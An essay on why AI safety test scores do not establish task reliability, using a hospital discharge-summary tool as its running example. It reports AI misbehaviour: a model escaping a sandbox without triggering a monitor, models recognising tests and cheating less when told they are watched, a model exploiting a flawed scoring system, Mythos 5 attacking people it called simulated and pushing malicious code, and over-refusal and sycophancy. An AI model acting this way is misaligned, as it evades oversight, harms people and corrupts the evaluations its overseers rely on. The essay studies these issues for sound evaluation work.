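When red teamers find failures, developers often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. For example, a model with a rate of 2% may not be safer than one with a rate of 8%.

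Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years and only 40% on the old one, the new treatment may be better. But if the researchers had counted survivors after two years for the new treatment and three for the old one, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues find that such mismatches are common in red teaming.

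Attack success rates depend partly on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan's estimate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra is based on 15 attempts at each scenario. Suppose another firm reports 2% for a different model but allows only one attempt. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that 2% would rise to about 26% over 15 attempts, so the model with the lower reported rate would be easier to break.

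Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates should describe comparable quantities, such as success on the same kinds of request by attackers with the same resources. The second, measurement validity, is that each test should accurately measure what it is meant to. A program that labels attacks as successful or unsuccessful may give different results from the experts who wrote the policy. A test can also use a definition of harm that is exact but useless, as in the paper's example of counting a response as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus".

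The choice of denominator can also change a result greatly. In December AISI reported on a simulation in which models tried to get out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can do. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The 45% better indicates how well the model can evade a monitor, while the 16% better indicates how often it did so in this test. Two laboratories could report these different figures for identical models if only one of them counted refusals.

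Even two results from the same test may be too imprecise to compare. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has half the harm rate of an old one whose rate is 1%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is under 25%. Those 520 prompts can still give decent evidence that one model's rate is below 1%, even though they are far too few to rank these two models reliably.

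### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. In one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its own conduct, in 96% of cases. 凤凰网 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

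Suppose a red-team test finds no bad behaviour in 300 runs. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. But if the thought of being tested came up in 288 of those runs, only the other 12 show how the model behaves without it. Twelve clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22%. The testers can keep the 1% bound if the thought doesn't affect the model's behaviour or comes up just as often in real use, but they need evidence from outside the test to know whether either is true.

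Using more prompts won't necessarily make a clean result stronger evidence of reliability. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one careful strategy because it has inferred that it is in a test, all its answers follow from that one inference. Ten thousand clean answers could then show little more than that the model recognised the test.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, and Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and tested one change to the prompt, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They are still a reason to be cautious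 about clean results, because Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other trap tasks but did exploit a flawed scoring system on an ordinary programming task.

Anthropic also measures the problem with tools that examine a model's internal workings during its automated tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked the idea of being in a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, which anyone trying to correct the test results would need to know. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

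The aftermath of the Mythos 5 incident shows how hard it is to tell whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well outside them. Newer models did better when the investigators tested them, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either better training or a better ability to recognise tests would explain the improvement, but only better training would give people reason to expect better behaviour outside the laboratory.

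A model's awareness of tests weakens a clean result as evidence much more than it weakens a failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

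Testers can make models less likely to suspect a test. AISI built software that imitates the setting of a coding assistant inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than they did with the standard tool. But in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in February, ten months before the 96% result, that models were telling tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

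### A clean result at the hospital

Suppose none of these problems applied to the model in the hospital's discharge tool. Its developer ran 3,000 independent trials with requests that fairly represented real attacks and scored them all by one sound rule. The model did not detect that it was being tested, and no trial produced harmful help. The upper bound on the rate of harmful help would then be 0.1%, and the vendor could truthfully print that figure in the brochure.

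The developer's 0.1% is the share of harmful requests that the model agreed to when it should have refused. A doctor's request for a discharge summary isn't harmful, so the figure doesn't measure how often the summaries contain dangerous errors, such as 40 units of insulin in place of 4. A manager whose hospital writes 30,000 summaries a year therefore can't take 0.1% of that number and conclude that at most 30 will be dangerous.

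The model could refuse every harmful request and still get a dose wrong in 5 out of 100 summaries. The rule of three also applies to wrong doses, but each trial then has to be a summary whose doses have been checked.

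## What evidence of task reliability looks like

A count of wrong doses in the discharge tool's summaries will mean little unless the hospital knows which records went into the tool, who decided what was a mistake, and whether a doctor had already corrected the summaries.

### The context of use

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the example of software that detects eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. In 2016 Gulshan and colleagues compared such software with the judgement of ophthalmologists. The software found most of the cases serious enough to need a specialist and raised few false alarms. Mukundan and colleagues consider this good evidence, partly because the disease is visible in the retina, so there is a medical reason to expect a photograph to show it. But the evidence covers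 only detection in photographs. A clinic wanting to use the software to decide whom to refer or treat would need further tests, because its cameras might take worse pictures and its patients might differ from those in the study.

A model's context of use is the exact task for which somebody will rely on its output, including the users, inputs and consequences involved. The concept is central to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The guidance is for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for a particular context of use, so a model can be credible for one task and not for another.

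The FDA sets out seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the context of use, and assesses the risk of relying on the model. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, and documents the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision would do. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and everyone in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours of monitoring. The company wants a model to pick out low-risk patients who can go home. The model's influence and the potential harm are both high, because the model alone would decide and a patient could have the reaction at home. In another example, a model checks how full each vial of a drug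 is, but the company also measures a sample of vials by other means. This gives the model less influence, so the company needs less evidence for it.

If the evidence is insufficient, the company can reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the model, or revise the context of use.

The FDA issued this guidance as a draft for comment, and FDA guidance does not bind companies even in final form. The agency had already issued final guidance in November 2023 that applied a similar method to computer models of medical devices. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten principles for AI in drug development, one of which calls for a clear context of use.

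The drug guidance doesn't cover a hospital's discharge summaries, but the hospital could use the same method. The tool's influence would be high if busy doctors signed what it wrote, and a wrong insulin dose can kill. The hospital could therefore reasonably ask for all of the following.

| Evidence | What the hospital would ask for |
|---|---|
| Context of use | A statement of the wards, patients and records the tool is for, who signs the summaries, and what an error could do |
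| Realistic inputs | Recent records from those wards, picked at random, including the messy ones |
| Correct answers | A list of each patient's medicines that pharmacists compiled without seeing the tool's list |
| Error rate | The number of summaries checked, the number with errors, and the margin of uncertainty |
| Severity | A separate count of errors that could injure a patient |
| Repeated runs | Results for the same record several times over, and for versions with the notes reordered or reworded |
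| The whole product | A test of the version on sale, at its normal settings, connected to the hospital's own systems |
| Human checks | The share of errors that the signing doctors catch |
| A comparison | The rate of the same errors when doctors write the summaries themselves |

### Counting errors

A vendor that picks its own test records can make almost any tool look good. Picking records at random from one hospital's archive is better, but the tool may not perform as well at another hospital. Mukundan and colleagues point out that when researchers randomly divide one dataset into training and test records, any quirk in the data ends up in both sets. If doctors at the vendor's first hospital always enter blood thinners in the same field, the tool may learn to look there, pass the test, and then miss the blood thinners at a hospital where doctors mention them in the notes.

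Simulated inputs have a similar problem. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites research on AI agents that handle shop customers' requests. The agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite than real ones.

The hospital also needs correct answers to compare with the tool's. Another study that Caban cites found flawed tasks in 7 of 10 popular tests for AI agents. In one test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. The study also found that language models acting as graders made arithmetic errors.

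Human graders make mistakes too, and a high rate of agreement between them can be misleading. Two pharmacists who each flagged 2% of summaries at random would agree on about 96% of them, because both would pass nearly everything. Researchers use statistics that correct for this, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 when the scores decide whether a system goes into use. Of the 55 papers on agent testing in his survey, 26 reported no such statistic.

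If the pharmacists check 300 summaries and find errors in six, the observed error rate is 2%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%. If they had found no errors, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1%.

The six errors may also differ in severity. Five might be misspelled clinic names and the sixth a missing blood thinner. A single error rate would count all six equally, so the hospital should count dangerous errors separately. But one dangerous error is too few for a precise estimate of how often they occur, and the hospital might need to check thousands of summaries to get that estimate.

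### Best of k and all of k

Testers often give a model several attempts at a task and must decide how to score them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ.

| Success rate on one attempt | At least one of 10 | All 10 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
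| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 82% | 36% |
| 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A model that succeeds on half its attempts scores 99.9% if testers count the best of ten attempts and 0.1% if they require all ten to succeed. Dangerous-capability tests often score the first way because attackers can retry, but a doctor who asks for one summary needs that summary to be right.

The last column is the one that matters to the hospital. If the tool writes 50 summaries a day and 98% are correct, only 36% of days will be free of errors. For 95% of days to be free of errors, the error rate would have to be about one in 1,000. The pharmacists' sample of 300 is too small to distinguish an error rate of 1%, which would leave about 60% of days free of errors, from a rate of 4%, which would leave only about 13%.

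These figures assume that errors are independent. At the other extreme, the connection to the laboratory might fail one day in 50 and spoil every summary written that day. The tool would still get 98% of summaries right, and 98% of days would be free of errors, but on each bad day the hospital would send out 50 wrong summaries. This single fault would also be much easier to fix than independent errors.

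An average can hide differences between tasks. One model might solve half of its tasks every time and never solve the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. Both average 50% on a single attempt. Over ten attempts at each task, the first model still gets half the tasks right every time, and the second almost none. A buyer could use the first model by finding out which tasks it can do and giving it only those.

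### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both scores on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as the names or layout. The Google researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

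On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. A stricter score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 right answers out of 16. The five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. When one right answer in 16 was enough, all five scored 100%.

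The researchers needed a formula for this because they had six answers to each question but wanted scores for sets of four. There are 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If a model got five of the six right, only 5 of those 15 sets are all correct, so its consistency score for that question is 33%, even though 83% of its answers were right. Every set contains at least one right answer, so the model's best-of-four score is 100%. The consistency score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions.

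Small differences on single tries became large ones when the researchers required consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the 16-answer score. (Refusals account for 4.4 points of the larger gap, and a buyer would probably count a refusal to do simple work as a failure too.)

Repeating a question wouldn't have revealed most of Astra's weaknesses. It answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly four times out of four. Its score fell to 92.4% when it also had to get all the variants right. A hospital that ran one record through the tool ten times could therefore see ten perfect summaries and still get a bad one when a nurse entered the same facts in a different order.

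Models from different companies also tended to fail the same questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and did much better on the other three. If a vendor offers a second model to check the first one's work, the hospital shouldn't multiply their error rates to estimate how many mistakes will get past both, because the second model may miss the same things as the first.

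Settings greatly affected some models' scores. Astra's 16-answer score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at its lowest reasoning setting, while Gemini 4 Neon's hardly changed. A vendor that lowers the setting to save money could be selling a much less reliable product than the model's published scores suggest.

About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% for consistency on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures. More reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If the discharge tool reads both scanned letters and typed notes, the hospital should test the two separately.

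Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. They also have no human score to compare with the 16-answer score. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, and in 86 of the 136 families, all four people who tried the question solved it. But these were four different people answering once each, and they didn't see the variants. The test is good evidence that single-try accuracy can hide inconsistency, but it doesn't measure how reliable a model would be on the hospital's discharge summaries.

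### Factual accuracy in system cards

A system card's sections on factual accuracy and hallucination give some evidence of how often a model is right. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. The model had to answer without looking anything up. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and a question the model declines to answer counts as zero.

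A reader can't get an error rate from that score alone. A model would score 0.57 if it answered 57% of the questions correctly and declined the rest, or if it answered every question and got 21.5% wrong. Anthropic charts the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers separately, so that chart is a better place to look for errors.

A model can also score high and still be bad at admitting ignorance. One that answered 80% of questions correctly, got 15% wrong and declined to answer 5% would score 0.65, higher than Mythos 5.1. But when it didn't know the answer, it would give a wrong one three times out of four.

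The hospital's tool works from the patient's record, so what it does when something is missing from the record matters more than how well it recalls facts. Anthropic tested something like this for Claude Mythos Preview, its restricted model from April. The tests included requests that mentioned a missing attachment or contained an unfilled blank. According to a summary of the card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model avoided making up the missing material 93.8% of the time. It scored 84.8% on requests that called for a tool it didn't have, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests short factual answers, Mythos Preview got 70.2% right.

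The 93.8% is closer to the hospital's problem than the 70.2%, because a discharge tool will sometimes receive a record without the latest blood results. But it doesn't estimate how often the tool would invent a result, because Anthropic wrote the requests to elicit made-up answers, and the vendor's software might flag the missing results to the model or give no sign that they are missing.

System cards also contain a few assessments of long pieces of professional work. In the biology trial of Mythos 5.2, experts read the teams' reports. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic concludes that the model is highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis but judges the relative importance of technical details poorly. A discharge summary depends on that kind of judgement, since the hospital doctor has to decide which of 40 test results the family doctor needs to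 see. But the trial concerned the design of experiments, and a model could be bad at that and good at summarising a hospital stay, so the hospital would have to test it on discharge summaries.

### Legal research tools

In 2024, Stanford researchers tested commercial products on professional work. Lawyers had already got into trouble for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the large legal publishers were selling research tools that they said avoided the problem. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. These tools search a database of real legal documents, then have a language model write an answer from what they find.

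Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote 202 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* and registered their plan before running the test. Some were ordinary research questions. Others depended on a particular place or date, asked for a simple fact, or contained a false assumption. One of these asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had been in the majority. The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products, and GPT-4 without a legal database.

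The researchers checked by hand whether each answer was correct and whether the sources it cited supported it. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source for something the source did not support. Checking the sources matters because a link to a real case can make a false statement look more trustworthy. They counted refusals, and answers without proper support, as incomplete.

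| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 43% |

The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so the vendors were right that searching a database helps, but wrong to suggest that it solved the problem. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so a lawyer would have found it much less useful. With 202 questions, a measured rate of 17% is consistent with a true rate of about 12% to 23%.

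The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool, because the company had not given the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for general legal research, and then let the researchers test the Westlaw product. It also said its own tests had found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate on the questions customers typically asked. That figure and the study's could both be right, since the Stanford researchers had deliberately included hard questions. A law firm choosing a tool would have needed to know which set of questions was more like its own work, but outsiders couldn't inspect the company's test.

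All of these products have changed since then, so the percentages are out of date. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of ChatGPT and three legal research products with human lawyers. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The largest legal publishers did not take part. The lawyers' score matters because it gives buyers a baseline. A tool that is wrong on one question in five may be acceptable if lawyers are wrong at least as often on the same questions.

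Longer legal work is harder to score than single questions. Suppose graders check each brief a model writes against 20 criteria, and the model meets each criterion 92% of the time. If the criteria are independent, the formula pᵏ applies again, and only about 19% of the briefs will meet all 20. Missing one criterion might be trivial or might lose the case, so a law firm would need to know which ones the model missed before deciding how much to check its work.

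### Testing the product with its users

None of these legal scores account for the lawyer who reads the answer before using it. Suppose the hospital's tool makes an error in 2% of summaries and doctors catch 80% of those errors. Then 0.4% of summaries reach patients with a mistake, or about one every five days at 50 summaries a day. A more accurate model might make errors in only 1% of summaries, but it would do more harm if doctors came to trust it and caught only half of the errors, because 0.5% of summaries would then reach patients with a mistake.

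A randomised trial can measure the combined effect of an AI tool and the user's checking, which a test of the model alone can't do. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave law students six legal tasks and assigned them to use a legal AI tool called Vincent AI, OpenAI's o1-preview model, or no AI. Both kinds of AI improved the quality of the work on most tasks. Work done with o1-preview contained some more hallucinations than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent AI contained about the same number. Practising lawyers with a deadline might check more or less carefully than students in an experiment.

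*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such a trial can go wrong. People in the group without AI may use a chatbot anyway, which makes the tool look less effective than it is. People in the two groups may also influence each other. If the hospital assigned individual patients at random, the same doctors would write summaries with and without the tool, and might carry habits from one to the other. Assigning whole wards would be better, although the trial would then need more wards.

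The trial's result would apply only to the tool, task and users studied, and the guidelines recommend treating any single study this way. They also recommend fixing the model version for the whole study. Vendors often update AI products, and an update halfway through would make the result an average of two versions, one of which the hospital could no longer buy. After the trial, the hospital would need notice of each update and time to rerun at least its test records on the new version before using it to write summaries for patients.

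## Does a safe model have to be an accurate one?

Checking hundreds of discharge summaries takes pharmacists away from other work, so a hospital manager may hope that the developer's safety tests have made some of the checking unnecessary. People seldom write out the reasoning behind this hope, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The model passed its safety tests.
2. The tests were serious.
3. A model that passes serious safety tests is trustworthy.
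4. A trustworthy model gives correct answers.
5. Therefore, the hospital can rely on the model to write discharge summaries.

### Where the argument breaks down

Premise 1 may be true only in a weaker sense than "passed" suggests. A model can stay below a danger threshold because it lacks ability, and developers release some models that have crossed one. The hospital can still accept premise 1 for the sake of argument, and it can accept premise 2 because the large developers put a lot of skilled work into their tests.

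The argument fails because "trustworthy" changes meaning between premises 3 and 4. Serious safety tests give people a reason to trust a model not to help an attacker or deceive its user, which is the sense in premise 3, but premise 4 is about trusting the model to get things right. Similarly, a bank that checks a new cashier for a criminal record learns something about whether the cashier will steal, but nothing about whether the cashier can add.

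The manager could try to repair the argument by giving "trustworthy" a single meaning. If it means unlikely to help attackers or deceive users, the tests support premise 3, but premise 4 is false because a model with no bad tendencies can still misread a drug chart. If it means giving correct answers, premise 4 is true by definition. But premise 3 then means that a model that refuses to help with weapons will also get insulin doses right, and the tests didn't cover insulin doses.

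Even correct answers might not be enough, because people have to use them. Mukundan and colleagues cite a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those who used a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, although the models had done well when tested alone. Some users gave the model incomplete information, and some didn't follow its good advice.

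### What a test score is valid for

Researchers who study educational tests would say the hospital's argument lacks validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a test result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces how the idea developed. At first, researchers considered a test valid for whatever it predicted, so an entrance exam was valid if students with high marks went on to do well.

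That approach doesn't work for attributes such as anxiety, which have no single outcome to compare the scores with. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl argued that a test of such an attribute needs a pattern of evidence that its scores mean what people take them to mean, which they called construct validity. Messick later argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test itself. A spelling test can be valid for deciding which pupils need help with spelling but not for deciding who should study medicine.

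In 2013 Kane divided the reasoning from a test result to a decision into four inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) notes that he also thought more ambitious claims need more evidence. Suppose a model has refused all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. The developer wants to use the result to decide whether to release the model, and a hospital wants to use it to decide whether the model can write summaries.

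| Kane's inference | What the developer needs to show | What the hospital has |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from responses to a score | Graders recognised refusals correctly | Nobody graded a summary |
| Generalisation: from the test tasks to similar ones | The model would refuse other requests of the same kind | The test contained no summaries to generalise from |
| Extrapolation: from the test to real use | The model would refuse real attackers | Nobody tried the tool on the hospital's records |
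| Decision: from expected performance to action | Misuse would be rare enough to justify release | Nobody knows how many dangerous errors would reach patients |

The developer may have good evidence for all four of its inferences. Testing the model on another 3,000 harmful requests would strengthen the developer's case but not the hospital's. The hospital needs the kind of evidence on the earlier checklist, starting with summaries that someone has checked against the records.

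Summaries can contain errors that a refusal test would never reveal. Mukundan and colleagues describe how a model can turn a "possible drug reaction" into a "drug allergy", or leave out a test whose result is still pending, so that an open question looks settled. In a study they cite, Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones probably do better, but a hospital would have to check their summaries in the same way to find out by how much.

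### Several things called "safety"

The manager can't assume that a good safety score reflects a general soundness that would show in the summaries too, because models that do well on one safety test don't always do well on others. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and compared the resulting rankings in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge mostly ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often didn't, and some pairs ranked the models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts.

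Researchers have found some benchmarks that seem to measure something other than what they are labeled as measuring. One is BBQ, which developers often report as their only test of bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

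Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that they needed at least three underlying traits to explain how models scored on eight safety benchmarks. They called these traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between refusal strictness and truthfulness was 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about a model's truthfulness from how strictly it refused harmful requests.

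They caution that the names summarize statistical patterns, and one benchmark in the truthfulness group tests refusals. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a general soundness. Test makers often don't look for evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, slightly under half of which reported no such data or supporting argument.

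### Safety scores that rise with ability

Some safety scores do correlate with accuracy, which gives the manager a better defence. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 ability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by ability. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

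| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks studied, including TruthfulQA, were closely tied to ability. A high TruthfulQA score is therefore a reason to expect a more able model, which will probably make fewer mistakes in summaries. But the hospital could learn this more directly from an ordinary test of ability. If the vendor's "safety testing" meant tests on jailbreaks or weapons, a better score may be a sign of lower ability. Among the models studied, those that scored as safer on these tests tended to be less able, and those that looked safest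 on weapons knowledge were mostly the weakest.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the hospital's question by measuring success at useful work with 40 customer-service tasks for a shop. Models that did better on two tests of academic knowledge also tended to complete more of these tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. After accounting for that knowledge, the researchers detected no further connection between task success and any of three safety scores. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only a correlation above roughly 0.6, so the safety scores may carry some useful information that the study missed.

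One of those scores, from AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so it also gives a model that tries and fails through incompetence the same credit as one that refuses.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't give the hospital an error rate. Ren and colleagues compared rankings, and three models that get 1%, 2% and 3% of summaries wrong rank the same as three that get 10%, 20% and 30% wrong. The hospital could learn which model is likely to be best without learning whether it is accurate enough to use.

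Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of benchmark results in earlier research. Squaring that figure shows that one result accounts for only about 31% of the variation in another.

### Careful developers

A company that takes great care over the risk of biological weapons might well take care over accuracy too. Its engineers are used to testing things, and its managers have shown they will spend money on problems most customers never see.

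Some evidence suggests that developers differ in how much care they take. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets, and separately tried to jailbreak them. Some companies' models behaved better than others with similar academic knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for knowledge, the company that built a model accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in scores on the fictional situations and over half on the jailbreak tests. The researchers tested only a few models from each company and don't claim that the companies' practices caused the differences.

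These findings are about safety, but the manager needs them to hold for accuracy too. A developer with a limited budget can spend it on weapons tests and leave customers to test the model on medical records. Whether the developer took reasonable care may matter to a court, but a careful developer can still sell a model that copies doses incorrectly. The vendor's care matters too, because the developer's good habits don't extend to the vendor's software.

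The careful-developer argument is more useful earlier, when the hospital is deciding which tools to try. If two vendors offer similar products and one uses a model whose developer publishes detailed results and corrects its mistakes in public, the hospital has a fair reason to try that vendor's tool first.

### Honest models

Developers also train models to be honest, but an honest model can still say false things. Ren and colleagues discuss the difference between honesty and truthfulness. A model is truthful if what it says matches the world, and honest if what it says matches what it "believes". Suppose the record lists a patient's old dose of a blood thinner, and the model copies that dose into the summary as the current one. The summary is wrong, but the model hasn't been dishonest.

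Honesty training should reduce invented facts and hidden failures more than it reduces misreadings. If the connection drops the last day's blood results, an honest model should tell the doctor that it can't find them, rather than invent normal ones, so that the doctor knows to look.

The hospital could work out the error rate from the model's own output if the model flagged missing information and also gave a well-calibrated probability that each dose was correct. Well calibrated means that doses given a 90% probability are correct 90% of the time. But someone would first have to establish that the model is well calibrated on discharge summaries, and the only way to do that is to compare its probabilities with checked summaries.

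A model may also be poorly calibrated on other material. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. More able models were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. A doctor who types "no change to medication, correct?" needs a model that will point out any change recorded in the chart. The models in that study are now old, and newer training may have reduced these problems.

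### Wrong answers that harm patients

In medicine, a wrong answer can itself be a safety failure. If a vendor's brochure for hospitals calls the model "safe", a manager could fairly say that the claim must cover wrong doses.

The manager is right that "safety" can include correct doses, but this makes the vendor's claim harder to support, because a model that has passed tests for weapons and jailbreaks has then passed only some of the tests it needs. The manager can choose either sense of "safety", but has to use the same one for the tests and the conclusion.

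Researchers have built tests of safety in the hospital's sense. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model's advice could cause severe harm if a doctor followed it exactly. A panel of 29 physicians rated thousands of actions that a doctor might take in 100 cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. For 20 general and medical language models and four clinical search tools, the figure ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

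More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A search for dangerous statements would have missed these omissions. The scoring was strict, since a model could lose credit for an action it implied but didn't state. But nobody could have worked out the range from the models' refusal rates, and Wu and colleagues conclude that developers need to measure clinical safety explicitly.

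This is much more relevant to the hospital's question than a jailbreak test. But the cases came from outpatient consultations, and Wu and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to patients in hospital. The models were also giving advice, whereas the discharge tool reports what has already happened.

### Models that refuse too much

A model that refused every request would get full marks on a test made up only of harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, even though it would also refuse to write a discharge summary.

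Real models show a milder form of this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with one of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests tended to answer fewer of the harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer can therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

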